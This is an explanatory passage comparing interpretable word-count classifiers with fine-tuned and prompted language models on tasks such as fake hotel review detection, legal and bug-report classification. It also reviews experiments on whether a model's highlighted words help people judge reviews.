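A writer can change a fake review's score without making the review any more truthful. In the toy model with two words, an invented review that mentions Chicago three times scores −3. If the writer replaces "Chicago" with "the city" and mentions a bathroom once, the review scores 1 and passes as genuine. Lipton makes the same point about credit scores. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, which doesn't make them any more able to repay. Publishing the word list could help people who write fake reviews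 more than it helps people who try to detect them.

Researchers usually check doubtful associations by collecting new data. Testing the classifier on hotels in another city would show whether its accuracy depends on *Chicago*, but not why the word appeared in the reviews. To investigate that, an experiment could hide the hotel's website from half the paid writers and compare how often each group names the city. This would require paying for a new set of reviews and would answer the question for only one word.

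Post-hoc explanations of neural networks don't reveal causes either. If BERT relies on *Chicago*, LIME can at best show that it does. Haufe and colleagues add that methods which highlight suppressors are a poor starting point for finding causes, since some of the highlighted features aren't even associated with the label.

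## How much accuracy does a word-count model give up?

A linear SVM on word counts often comes within one to four percentage points of a fine-tuned transformer at identifying a text's topic, but falls about 14 points behind at judging the sentiment of single sentences. On the hotel reviews, the best fine-tuned BERT beat the word-count model by roughly three points. Prompted language models range from far worse than a word-count model to far better.

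### Five benchmarks

Scherp and colleagues trained a linear SVM on the TF-IDF values of single words and fine-tuned DeBERTa, an improved version of BERT. The table gives the percentage of test texts that each model labelled correctly. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | Average length | Linear SVM | DeBERTa | Gap in points | Cut in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
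| Reuters news, 8 topics | 119 | 97.5 | 98.3 | 0.8 | 32% |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 126 | 94.7 | 97.1 | 2.4 | 45% |
| 20 discussion groups | 551 | 83.4 | 87.6 | 4.2 | 25% |
| Medical abstracts, 23 diseases | 285 | 67.4 | 75.9 | 8.5 | 26% |
| Film-review sentences, 2 classes | 25 | 76.4 | 90.0 | 13.6 | 58% |

The 0.8-point gap on the smaller Reuters set is about 18 stories out of 2,189. But a small gap is partly the result of an easy dataset. DeBERTa leads by much less on the 52 Reuters topics than on the medical abstracts, yet it cuts the error rate by almost half on Reuters and by only a quarter on the abstracts.

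The comparison slightly favours DeBERTa because Scherp and colleagues tuned the transformers' learning rates and batch sizes but left the SVM on its default settings.

### Why single sentences are hard

Weights on single words can't represent a phrase such as *not bad*, which can determine the label of a 25-token sentence. In a long text, hundreds of other words can outweigh a misleading word. This fits Wang and Manning's results, where the SVM did about 11 points worse on film-review sentences than on full-length reviews.

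Word order explains only part of the gap. An SVM that also uses runs of three words reaches 77.4% on the film sentences, one point more than with single words. Older neural networks, which read words in order but had far less pretraining on general text, score between 77.3% and 81.5% in the results Scherp and colleagues collected. BERT scores 86.6%. Most of DeBERTa's lead therefore probably comes from its pretraining, which covered words and phrases that the 7,108 training sentences don't contain.

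The medical abstracts are long enough that a single phrase should rarely matter, but only 3,357 are available for training, about 146 per disease. A pretrained model may treat two medical terms as related even if only one appears in the training abstracts, whereas an SVM ignores the term that doesn't appear.

Results from larger language models don't clearly support this explanation. A fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters got 68.0% on the abstracts, barely better than the SVM's 67.4%. But in the study that reported this figure, BERT scored only 65.7%, almost six points below the BERT that Scherp and colleagues trained themselves. All of that study's models may therefore have been poorly trained. Seven fine-tuned Llama 2 models working together reached 77.4%.

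### Many labels, some of them rare

For texts that can have several labels, Scherp and colleagues used a different word-count model, a neural network with one wide hidden layer. It is a reasonable stand-in for a linear SVM because their scores differ by no more than about 1.3 points on any of the five datasets above.

The results again depend on the task. On Reddit comments labelled with 27 emotions, the word-count network has an F1 of 40.1, compared with 56.5 for DeBERTa. On economics papers with 5,661 possible subject labels, the word-count network scores 45.4, above BERT (42.1) and DeBERTa (41.4) and just below the best model, T5 (45.6). Scherp and colleagues suggest that a model trained from scratch may adapt more easily to a collection where a few labels are common and thousands are rare.

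The F1 in those comparisons is an average over documents, so rare labels hardly affect it, and it doesn't show whether word counts work well for them. Two other news collections also have macro-F1 scores, which weight all labels equally. On both, RoBERTa, another improved version of BERT, leads the word-count network by about 7 points on micro-F1 and about 15 on macro-F1. The loss from using word counts is therefore roughly twice as large when rare labels count as much as common ones.

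### Legal texts and BERT's reading limit

LexGLUE is a collection of legal datasets whose creators published results for a linear SVM and seven transformers. They paid little attention to the SVM and didn't report its training time. Lin and colleagues noticed that it was competitive on four of the six classification tasks, and reran both kinds of model. The scores are micro-F1:

| Dataset | Average words | Published SVM | Published BERT | Lin and colleagues' SVM, tuned cut-offs | Lin and colleagues' BERT |
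|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, task A | 1,662 | 64.5 | 71.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 |
| European Court of Human Rights, task B | 1,662 | 74.6 | 79.7 | 76.1 | 69.8 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 6,860 | 78.2 | 68.3 | 78.9 | 67.1 |
| European Union laws | 1,204 | 71.3 | 71.4 | 74.7 | 70.8 |
| Contract provisions | 113 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.2 | 87.0 |
| Unfair terms of service | 33 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.1 | 95.4 |

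Lin and colleagues ran BERT as an ordinary user would, with a standard software package and a search over settings. It scored 61.9 on task A, while their simplest SVM, without tuned cut-offs, scored 64.0. Without the SVM for comparison, BERT's score would not have looked wrong. But BERT took hours to train and the SVM took 28 seconds, so they expected BERT to score higher and looked for the cause.

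BERT reads only the first 512 tokens of a text by default, and the average human rights case has 1,662 words. A word-count model has no such limit, since a longer text only changes the counts. LexGLUE avoided the problem by cutting each case into 64 segments of up to 128 tokens, running BERT on every segment, and combining the results with a second network. When Lin and colleagues did the same, their score on task A rose from 61.9 to 70.2.

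The SVM's clearest win is on the Supreme Court opinions. Even with segments, BERT scored 70.8 when Lin and colleagues ran it, more than seven points behind the SVM. One reason may be that 64 segments of 128 tokens hold only 8,192 tokens. The average opinion has 6,860 words, and BERT splits many words into several tokens, so BERT probably still misses the end of many opinions. Vocabulary seems to matter as well, because two BERT models pretrained on legal text scored 76.4 and 76.6.

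The comparison somewhat favors the SVM because the linear models trained on both the training and validation sets, while BERT used the validation set only to choose settings. When Lin and colleagues retrained BERT on both sets, its score on European Union laws rose from 70.8 to 75.6, above the SVM's 74.7. On Supreme Court opinions it rose to 71.4, still well below the SVM.

The near-tie on terms of service is also partly a result of the scoring. No unfair term applies in 89% of the texts, and the scoring counts "no label" as its own class, so every model gets about 95. The published macro-F1 scores are 78.8 for the SVM and 81.3 for BERT.

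Splitting long texts into segments for BERT doesn't always help. About 26% of the messages in the 20 discussion groups are longer than BERT's limit of 512 tokens. Lin and colleagues got 85.3% accuracy there with an SVM, 84.0% with BERT on default settings, 85.6% with BERT after a search over settings, and 84.9% with BERT on segments. A user who skipped the search would have had a slower and slightly less accurate classifier than the SVM.

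### Training on one kind of text, testing on another

Benchmarks usually draw the training and test texts from the same source, but a deployed classifier may have to label texts from a different one. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) trained models to label Amazon reviews from one product category, such as software, as positive, neutral or negative, then tested them on other categories. A linear model averaged 57.4% and RoBERTa 73.0%, where guessing would give about 33%.

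The gap of almost 16 points is large even for sentiment. The words that praise a piece of software may not occur in reviews of pet food, and a linear model can't apply what it learned about some words to different ones. The model also had little to learn from, because each category had only 3,000 reviews. Rammouz and colleagues removed stop words and used only single words. Standard stop-word lists include *not*, so the model may have lost even the weak clue that *not* provides.

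A repeat of the test used offensive tweets from 15 US cities, with the models trained on one city at a time. The linear model averaged 79.0% and RoBERTa 87.8%. Offensive words probably vary less between cities than words of praise do between products, which would explain the smaller gap.

In Polish, however, the transformer's lead shrinks slightly on texts unlike the training data. *Baszta* compares logistic regression with a fine-tuned Polish BERT of 124 million parameters on labelling hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. On texts similar to the training data, logistic regression has a macro-F1 of 0.868 and BERT has 0.911. On 520 harmful requests written in a different style, the scores fall to 0.462 and 0.496, which reduces the gap from 4.3 points to 3.4.

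The narrower gap is weak evidence because the test portion of the 520 requests contains only four vulgar ones, yet vulgarity makes up a fifth of the macro-F1. The transformer's score also depends heavily on its cut-offs. It reaches 0.699 when they are tuned on part of the same benchmark, but it then flags every harmless text as crime, so nobody could deploy it that way. Micro-F1 is no better a guide, because 97% of the requests involve crime. A rule that gives every request the single label "crime" scores 0.910 on the test portion, higher than either model's micro-F1 at its deployable setting (0.642 and 0.778).

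The Polish baseline may also have done well on new texts because it counts runs of three to five letters as well as words and word pairs. Polish words have many endings, and letter runs let the model match a new form of a word to forms it saw in training. Scherp and colleagues expect word counts to do relatively well in languages with rich word forms, where word order matters less. But a reader learns very little from a weight on a fragment such as *owa*, so this model's accuracy doesn't show how accurate a model with a readable word list would be.

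### Fine-tuned language models on bug reports

Kanatov, Bayan and Boranbayev (2026), in *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs*, used reports about the programming tool Eclipse. The task is to predict from the description whether the recorded severity of a bug is critical, major, minor or trivial. They tested every model on the same 2,000 reports, with the four levels about equally common:

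| Model | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 without duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.484 | 0.471 |
| Logistic regression | 0.489 | 0.474 |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 0.518 | 0.508 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 0.485 | 0.478 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.526 | 0.524 |

The SVM is about four points behind the best model. CodeBERT is a 125-million-parameter version of BERT pretrained on program code and text. Llama 3 is more than 60 times larger than CodeBERT but does not perform detectably better, and Qwen 2.5 does no better than logistic regression.

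About 8% of the test reports also appear in the training set. Removing these duplicates lowers the SVM's score by 0.013 and Llama's by only 0.002, so the duplicates had slightly inflated the SVM's score. But Kanatov and colleagues also gave the word-count models less training data, 12,800 reports compared with 16,000 for the neural models.

The balanced test set may understate Llama's advantage. In the full collection, almost half the eligible reports are major and only 7% are trivial. Kanatov and colleagues estimate that with this mix, macro-F1 would fall by 0.009 for Llama, 0.056 for CodeBERT, and 0.046 to 0.078 for the word-count models. They assume that each model would make the same kinds of errors at these frequencies, and they had no test set with the natural mix to check the estimate on.

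No model predicts bug severity well here, possibly because the labels are inconsistent. Earlier research found that about half of duplicate bug reports have conflicting severity labels, even though they describe the same problem. When labelers disagree this often, a model that understands the text better can't gain much accuracy.

### One model for many tasks

A word-count classifier needs training examples for every new task, while some neural models can take a new question and a list of possible answers as input. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) compares one such model, Laya, which has 421 million parameters, with logistic regression classifiers that use words, word pairs and short runs of letters. A separate classifier was trained for each of six tasks. The classifiers got 89.9% right overall and Laya got 84.2%.

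Unequal training data explain much of this result. On the multilingual task, the classifier learned from 1,707 examples and Laya from 399. On a set of human resources questions, the classifier learned from 443 examples and Laya from none. On the other four tasks combined, Laya instead scored higher, at about 92% compared with 88% for the classifiers. Language models labeled the data for all six tasks, so these figures measure agreement with a language model, not with people.

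The human resources questions still give a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost by not collecting examples. Laya got 84.2% right with no examples, while a classifier that takes about a millisecond per text got 90.1% right with 443 examples.

### Speed and size

The accuracy gaps are small beside the differences in cost:

| Comparison | Word-count model | Neural models |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a LexGLUE dataset | 2 seconds to 4 minutes | BERT: 3 to 44 hours |
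| Number of weights for a LexGLUE dataset | 50,000 to 15 million | 110 to 149 million |
| Classifying one bug report | 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds | CodeBERT: 49 milliseconds; Llama 3 8B: 1.3 seconds |
| Classifying one item in Khan and Tiwari's tasks | 1.2 milliseconds | Laya: 132 milliseconds |
| Stored size in Khan and Tiwari's tasks | 2.3 MiB per task | Laya: 804 MiB for all tasks |

At these speeds, a laptop would take less than five minutes to classify a million bug reports with a word-count model, about 14 hours with CodeBERT, and 15 days with Llama 3. The ratios are approximate because Kanatov and colleagues timed the word-count models on a whole batch of reports and the neural models on one report at a time, and Khan and Tiwari timed Laya on a computer that was also running other jobs.

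BERT's training times on the legal data include the search over settings, and BERT ran on four graphics processors while the linear models ran on an ordinary processor. With default settings, BERT still took between 40 minutes and almost 9 hours to train, while the SVM with tuned cut-offs took between 3 seconds and 28 minutes.

### Prompted language models

Scherp and colleagues include 2023 results for GPT-3.5 with 16 examples per category in its prompt. It got 91.6% right on both Reuters sets, compared with 97.5% and 94.7% for the SVM. On the film sentences it got 89.2%, almost 13 points better than the SVM and about as good as DeBERTa.

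A more elaborate method raised these scores to 98.8%, 97.0% and 92.4%. It prompted GPT-3.5 to list clues before giving a label, used a fine-tuned RoBERTa to find the most relevant examples, and took a vote over several answers. Scherp and colleagues point out that anyone with a fine-tuned RoBERTa could use it to classify the texts directly, which would take much less computation.

*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* reports a much worse result for prompting. The task is to assign computer support requests to one of eight queues. On the same 1,000 tickets, a linear SVM got 86.7% right and a fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, got 87.9%. The best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5 with three examples per queue, got 47.7%, followed by GPT-4o-mini with 45.9% and Qwen 2.5 7B with 44.7%.

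This comparison mostly reflects how much information each model had about the queues. The SVM learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the language models received only the queue names and at most 24 examples, with no definitions. Nobody could tell from the names alone which tickets this company files under *Miscellaneous* and which under *Internal Project*. The paper acknowledges this and lists a prompt with definitions as an important future test.

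Near-copies of training tickets in the test set don't explain the gap. About 7% of the test tickets closely resemble a training ticket, but in the paper, keeping similar tickets on the same side of the split left the accuracy of logistic regression at about 85%.

Definitions may not be enough, however. Kanatov and colleagues defined each severity level in the prompt for the bug reports, but Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 without fine-tuning still scored only 0.305 and 0.321, far below the SVM. Both models labelled well over half the reports minor, though some of these labels may come from the scoring software, which recorded "minor" whenever an answer contained no valid label. A model that follows the official definitions will also disagree with the recorded labels if reporters often ignore those definitions.

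On the Amazon reviews, by contrast, prompted models beat everything else. This table brings the results together, as accuracy in per cent except for bug severity, which is macro-F1 times 100:

| Task | Word-count model | Fine-tuned transformer | Best model with a plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon sentiment, new categories | 57.4 | 73.0 | 75.1 (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Film-review sentences | 76.4 | 90.0 | 89.2 (GPT-3.5) |
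| Offensive tweets, new cities | 79.0 | 87.8 | 79.3 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Reuters news, 52 topics | 94.7 | 97.1 | 91.6 (GPT-3.5) |
| Bug severity | 48.4 | 51.8 | 32.1 (Qwen 2.5 7B) |
| Support tickets | 86.7 | 87.9 | 47.7 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |

Prompted models do best on labels that have their ordinary meaning, like "positive", and worst on labels that depend on one organisation's habits, which a classifier can learn only from that organisation's examples. This pattern comes from six tasks with different models and prompts, so it could have other causes. For instance, the Reuters stories and film reviews have been public for decades, and language models may have seen the test texts during training.

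None of these comparisons includes a frontier model from late 2026. The prompted models are either several years old or the small, cheap versions of their families. Stronger models would probably do better on sentiment and offensive language, and should make better use of a definition. But even a stronger model can't determine which queue a company uses for a type of ticket unless the prompt contains that information.

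A model is also more useful if its confidence helps to find its errors. If logistic regression passes a support ticket to a person whenever its highest probability is below 60%, it keeps 70.5% of the tickets and gets 95.0% of those right. GPT-4o-mini with examples reported 100% confidence on every ticket, including the 54% it got wrong, so its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

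### Linear models with help from a language model

Some methods are designed to close the gap while keeping the final model linear. The simplest don't need a language model. Scherp and colleagues include one that adjusts the idf factors by looking for words that match the category names, then trains an ordinary linear SVM. It gets 85.5% on the 20 discussion groups, which halves DeBERTa's lead, and 68.9% on the medical abstracts. Each word still has one weight, and anyone can inspect the adjusted factors.

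Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023) go further with Aug-Linear, in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with Large Language Models during Training*. A language model turns each word or short phrase t into a list of numbers e(t), called an embedding, in which words with similar meanings tend to have similar numbers. Aug-Linear adds up the embeddings of everything in the text and trains a linear model, with weights v, on the total. If c(t) is the number of times t occurs, the score is

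v·Σ c(t) e(t) + b = Σ c(t) (v·e(t)) + b

The right-hand side is an ordinary word-count classifier in which the weight of t is v·e(t). These weights can be computed once and stored in a list, so classifying a text doesn't require the language model.

Suppose *comfortable* has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), *cosy* has (0.8, 0.2), and training on hotel reviews gives v = (2, −1). The weight of *comfortable* is 2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 1.7, and that of *cosy* is 1.4. *Cosy* gets this weight even if it never occurs in the training reviews, whereas an ordinary SVM would give it no weight. Singh and colleagues report that Aug-Linear is more accurate than the same kind of model on plain word and phrase counts and sometimes beats GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

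Embeddings don't always help. The older fastText also puts a linear layer on top of pretrained word embeddings, and it does worse than the plain SVM on all five benchmarks in the figures Scherp and colleagues collected. The largest drop is on the medical abstracts, from 67.4% to 57.7%. Embeddings tend to give words with similar meanings similar weights, which helps when those words indicate the same class but may hurt when a classifier has to tell apart diseases whose names occur in similar sentences.

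Aug-Linear's weights still show exactly how each word affects the score, but the training texts alone no longer explain them. If a hotel's name gets a negative weight, guests in the training set may have disliked the hotel, or the language model may associate the name with something unpleasant. A reader of an ordinary SVM can look up every training text that contains the word, but Aug-Linear's weights also depend on the language model's own training data, which readers usually can't see.

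McInerney, Young and colleagues (2023) designed CHiLL, a method for classifying medical records that replaces words as features with answers to questions. Experts write the questions, such as whether a patient has a particular condition, and a language model answers them for each record. A linear classifier then learns a weight for each question. McInerney and colleagues found that these classifiers performed about as well as ones trained on reference versions of the same features, which didn't come from the language model.

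A model with 20 such questions is much closer to what Rudin means by a simple model than one with 10,000 words. A doctor can read all the weights in a minute, and the answers can reflect negation and context. But the model is slower, because a language model has to read every new text. Llama 3 took 1.3 seconds per answer on the bug reports, and at that speed 20 separate questions would take 26 seconds.

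The reader also has to trust the language model's answers. Suppose a classifier for hotel reviews adds 0.8 to the score when the answer to "Does the review describe the layout of the room?" is yes. The 0.8 is exact, but the language model may give the wrong answer, and the weights don't show which words led to it. A newer version of the language model could change the answers and the final labels even if every weight stayed the same. To check a decision, someone has to read the review and answer the questions again, which is practical for 20 questions about one text but not for every text the classifier handles.

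## Do people judge better when shown a linear model's explanations?

People tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones more accurately when they see which words a linear SVM weighs most heavily, provided colours show which class each word counts towards. They still do much worse than the SVM alone. Most of the gain seems to come from following the model more often, and the evidence that explanations help people notice its errors is weak.

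### Highlights, labels and stated accuracy

Lai and Tan had Mechanical Turk workers judge the 320 reviews held out from the SVM's training data. Each condition had 80 people who each judged 20 reviews, so every review got five judgements per condition. Everyone first practised on three reviews and saw the right answers.

In some conditions the display highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in the review, either all in one colour or as a heatmap with darker shades for larger weights. In another, people saw two similar training reviews, one genuine and one invented. The predicted label made the most difference:

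| What people saw besides the review | Reviews judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Predicted label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Predicted label and heatmap | 72.5% |
| Predicted label and a statement that the model is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights without the label raised accuracy only slightly, and even that gain may have come from the practice reviews. One was an invented review with many highlighted uses of *my*, and a participant described looking for the same thing in later reviews.

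Anyone who always copied the label would have been right 87% of the time. People may therefore have done better with the heatmap than with the label alone because they understood the model better, or only because they copied the label more often.

Lai and Tan falsely told some participants that the model was only 50% accurate. Those participants still did better than people who saw the model's predicted label with no accuracy figure, but this advantage disappeared when the message added that the model was right "5 out of 10 times".

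### Random highlights also help

Lai and Tan also tried a heatmap that highlighted random words. People agreed with the predicted label on 73.4% of reviews with random highlights and 78.7% with real ones. Both rates were significantly higher than when people saw the label alone.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) reanalysed these data in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. Compared with the label alone, real highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, similar reviews by 8, and random highlights by 7. Random highlights, which contained no information about the model, therefore gave about 70% of the benefit of real ones. The three-point difference between real and random highlights is uncertain, because the 95% intervals run from 7 to 13 points for real highlights and from 3 to 10 for random ones.

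Guo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to be careful about what explanations can add. Software computes an explanation from the text and the model's output, so the explanation contains no information about the review that isn't already in those two things. An ideal reader, who knew exactly how texts relate to labels, would gain nothing from it. An explanation can only help people who fail to use what is in front of them. The most it could add is

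(accuracy of an ideal reader) − (accuracy of someone who knows only how common each class is)

On the hotel reviews, people's decisions without an explanation captured only about a fifth of this difference, so they had plenty of room to improve. When people know so little, anything that pushes them towards a model with 87% accuracy will help, including random highlights.

### Did people notice the model's errors?

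Two of Lai and Tan's figures allow a rough estimate of how many errors people caught. Let c be the share of the model's right outputs that people accepted, and e the share of its wrong outputs that they accepted. Then

accuracy = 0.87c + 0.13(1 − e)

agreement with the model = 0.87c + 0.13e

When people saw the label and the heatmap, accuracy was 0.725 and agreement was 0.787. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.062 = 0.13(2e − 1), so e is about 0.74 and c is about 0.79. People rejected about 26% of the wrong outputs but also about 21% of the right ones.

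Lai and Tan report that people accepted correct outputs more often than wrong ones in all five conditions that showed a label. The difference was statistically significant only in the condition with stated accuracy and the one with random highlights. It was not significant with real highlights.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reached a similar result from the same data. Stating the model's accuracy helped people more than heatmaps did in distinguishing the reviews the model would judge better from those they would judge better themselves. The paper also calls the experiment poorly suited to testing whether a person and a model can do better together than either can alone, because the model was consistently better than the people. The people were right about half the time, so they had little to add to the model's judgments.

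A simple rule for combining judgements works almost as well as the heatmap. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure in which a person and a model judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. Suppose the people are right 51.1% of the time, the model is right 87% of the time, and their errors are independent. The procedure then has an accuracy of

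0.511 × 0.87 + 0.511 × 0.13 × 0.511 + 0.489 × 0.87 × 0.511 ≈ 0.70

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and where only the model is right and the second person agrees with it. The result is well above the 61.9% that people got with the label alone and close to the 72.5% they got with the heatmap. But nobody in this procedure sees an explanation, and both people are practically guessing, so an increase from 51% to 72% doesn't show that anyone has understood the model.

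The procedure takes extra work, since about half the hotel reviews need a second person. Berger and colleagues compared it with explained advice in 16 conditions from four datasets, and it did better in 11. It did worse in three, all on the hotel reviews, where the second person is little better than chance.

### Teaching people the patterns first

Highlights might help people more if someone taught them what to look for. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this in three experiments on the same reviews, each with 480 people, 80 per condition. Their SVM was 86.3% accurate.

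In one experiment, people got a tutorial but no help afterwards. Some read guidelines taken from research papers, for example that invented reviews contain more superlatives. Others worked through ten training reviews with coloured words. The software chose these reviews at random, to cover as many important words as possible, or to repeat important words after a gap. A last group got both the guidelines and the reviews chosen to repeat important words.

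People scored around 60% with every tutorial. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen reviews were significantly better than no tutorial, so choosing reviews more carefully had no detectable benefit. The condition accounted for 3.3% of the variation in people's scores (η² = 0.033). By a common rule of thumb, an η² of 0.01 is small, 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large.

Participants rated the tutorials more highly than the results justify. About 74% called theirs useful, and 90% did so for the combined tutorial, even though it had no significant effect on accuracy. People's own ratings therefore seem to be a poor measure of whether an explanation helped them.

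In another experiment, participants all took the combined tutorial, then got different kinds of help while judging. Unsigned highlights, which show that a word matters but not for which class, made no detectable difference. Signed highlights, with green for genuine and red for invented, raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%. Adding the predicted label, the guidelines or a statement of the model's accuracy did not improve it significantly further. Overall, the type of help had a large effect (η² = 0.23).

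Of the 320 people who had signed highlights, 26 beat the SVM on the 20 reviews they judged, compared with 2 of the 480 people without them. Lai and colleagues see this as a hopeful sign that people and models together can outperform models alone. This is weak evidence, because the SVM makes only two or three mistakes in 20 reviews on average, and a person can beat it on so few reviews by luck.

People also agreed with the SVM significantly more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Some of this difference would appear even if people ignored the SVM, so it isn't clear evidence that they noticed its errors. Someone who ignores the SVM and is right 60% of the time will agree with about 60% of its right outputs and 40% of its wrong ones.

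### SVM highlights against BERT's

The remaining experiment most directly tests whether a simple model's explanations help people more than a complex model's. Lai and colleagues compared highlights from the SVM with two kinds of highlights from a fine-tuned BERT, which was more accurate (90.9%). One kind used BERT's attention weights, and the other used LIME, which fits a small linear model to BERT's behaviour on altered copies of the text. Half the participants took a tutorial first. Nobody saw predicted labels, because BERT's more accurate labels would have given its groups an advantage.

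People did best with the SVM's highlights, worse with LIME's and worst with those from attention. The order was the same with and without a tutorial, and all the differences were significant. With a tutorial and SVM highlights, people got about 70% right. The type of highlight had a larger effect (η² = 0.13) than the tutorial (η² = 0.049).

The comparison with attention is unfair to BERT because attention highlights are unsigned, so they can't use colour to show which class a word supports. The experiment on types of help found no detectable benefit from unsigned highlights, even when they came from the SVM. The lack of class colours could therefore account for all of attention's disadvantage.

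Colour doesn't explain the SVM's lead over LIME, because LIME's highlights were coloured too. The SVM may have done better because it gives a word the same weight in every review, so what people learn from one review applies to the next, while BERT's important words vary more from text to text. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the SVM's highlights also worked better for people who had no tutorial to learn from.

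### Colours can give away the answer

When seven of the ten highlighted words are green and three are red, a reader can easily guess that the model's answer is "genuine". Lai and Tan left the signs out of their 2019 highlights to avoid revealing the predicted label in this way. If signed highlights already reveal the label, showing it as well should make little difference, and Lai and colleagues found no significant difference when they added it.

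Copying could explain the whole improvement. Suppose a person follows the SVM's answer on a share q of the reviews and guesses on the rest. To get 70% right, the person needs

0.863q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.70

which gives a q of about 0.55. Reading the SVM's answer off the colours in just over half the reviews is enough, and it takes no understanding of why any word is red or green.

Some people do use the colours this way. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022), a participant who got at least eight of ten reviews right with SVM highlights explained that a review was deceptive "if it has more red than green". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni call this heuristic "surprisingly effective" and suggest that it works because the SVM is so accurate.

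The SVM may also have beaten LIME because its colours showed the answer more clearly. LIME's weights only approximate what BERT does, so LIME's colours may often be mixed or misleading. This would explain why the SVM's advantage didn't depend on a tutorial, since people can count colours without training. Another possible explanation is that LIME picked words that made less sense to people, and the experiment can't separate the two.

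A computer could settle much of this without new participants by labelling all 320 reviews from their counts of red and green words, once with the SVM's highlights and once with LIME's. If counting gave 80% accuracy with the SVM's highlights and 65% with LIME's, there would be no need to assume that people understood the SVM better.

Revealing the model's answer is fine if the aim is more correct judgements, but it makes errors harder to notice, because a person who counts colours will tend to repeat the model's mistakes. Showing the label openly would at least let experimenters measure how often people reject it. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) uses a better design on the same task, though with BERT and LIME. Participants judge each review before and after they see the advice and highlights, so the experimenters can tell who changed a right answer to a wrong one.

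### Arguments built from patterns

Highlighted words might help people so little because single words leave out too much context. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested this with a logistic regression whose features are patterns, such as *nothing* followed closely by a positive word. For the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant", their example has these contributions:

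| Pattern | Contribution towards favourable |
|---|---|
| A positive word (*better*) | 1.2 |
| *hot sausages* | 0.5 |
| *nothing* | −0.4 |
| *nothing* followed by a positive word | −0.9 |
| Constant | −0.1 |

The total is 0.3, which gives a 57% probability that the sentence is favourable. An ordinary list puts *better* first, but the pattern with *nothing* cancels most of its effect, so *hot sausages* is arguably the real reason for the label. Their method treats each pattern as an argument for one class and links related patterns, so that a specific one can support or attack a more general one. It then adjusts the strength of each pattern before display, without changing the model's output.

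People found the adjusted strengths more sensible. On clothing reviews, these strengths had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69 with people's own ratings of the evidence, compared with 0.50 to 0.53 for the ordinary list.

The method did no better at helping people spot invented hotel reviews. A hundred people judged ten reviews, took a tutorial, judged the same ten again, and then judged them once more with signed highlights but no predicted label. The table shows the average number right out of ten:

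| Explanation | Before the tutorial | After it, without help | With highlights | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM words | 5.7 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 9.4 |
| Ordinary list of patterns | 5.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Arguments, top level only | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Arguments, with details on request | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 | 8.2 |

The tutorial alone didn't help significantly in any group, a less encouraging result than the 60% Lai and colleagues found. Highlights helped in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly. With only 25 people per method, the study probably couldn't detect a difference smaller than about one review in ten.

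The SVM got 1.2 more reviews right than the pattern model, but the people who saw its highlights did no better. If people had only copied the model, the more accurate model should have helped them more, but the samples are too small to tell whether it did. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that sensible explanations may not matter much for this task, since people can apply a useful pattern without knowing why it works.

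### Tasks that people can already do

All these experiments use the same hotel reviews, and results on other kinds of text look different. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a study in which people judged the sentiment of book and beer reviews with a model's help. Four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. People judge sentiment well without help, and the explanations contained almost no information missing from people's own decisions.

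Lai and colleagues draw a related distinction between two uses of machine learning. In some tasks, such as recognising objects, people supply the labels and the model learns to reproduce them. People need little help with these tasks. In others, such as detecting lies, the labels come from what actually happened, and the model may pick up patterns that nobody knew about.

Explanations could improve people's accuracy most on tasks they know little about, but people who know little are poorly equipped to notice the model's errors. It is therefore hard to find one task that shows both possible benefits. The hotel reviews are an extreme case, and results on them may be better evidence of how people use advice they can't evaluate than of how experts would check a classifier in their own field.

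People also have few chances to correct the model because the reviews were split at random into training and test sets. Every test review is about a Chicago hotel, so a rule about *Chicago* works as well on the test reviews as on the training reviews. Lai and colleagues point out that people might be more useful on reviews from another city, where they could see that the rule no longer makes sense.

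### Explaining why a word matters

Participants most often complained that they couldn't see why a word counted towards one class. Before their large experiments, Lai and colleagues watched 16 engineering students work through the tutorials while thinking aloud. All 12 who saw example reviews were confused about the highlighted words and made up their own reasons to help them remember. One student couldn't find "a rhyme or reason" for them, and seven memorised words or matched patterns.

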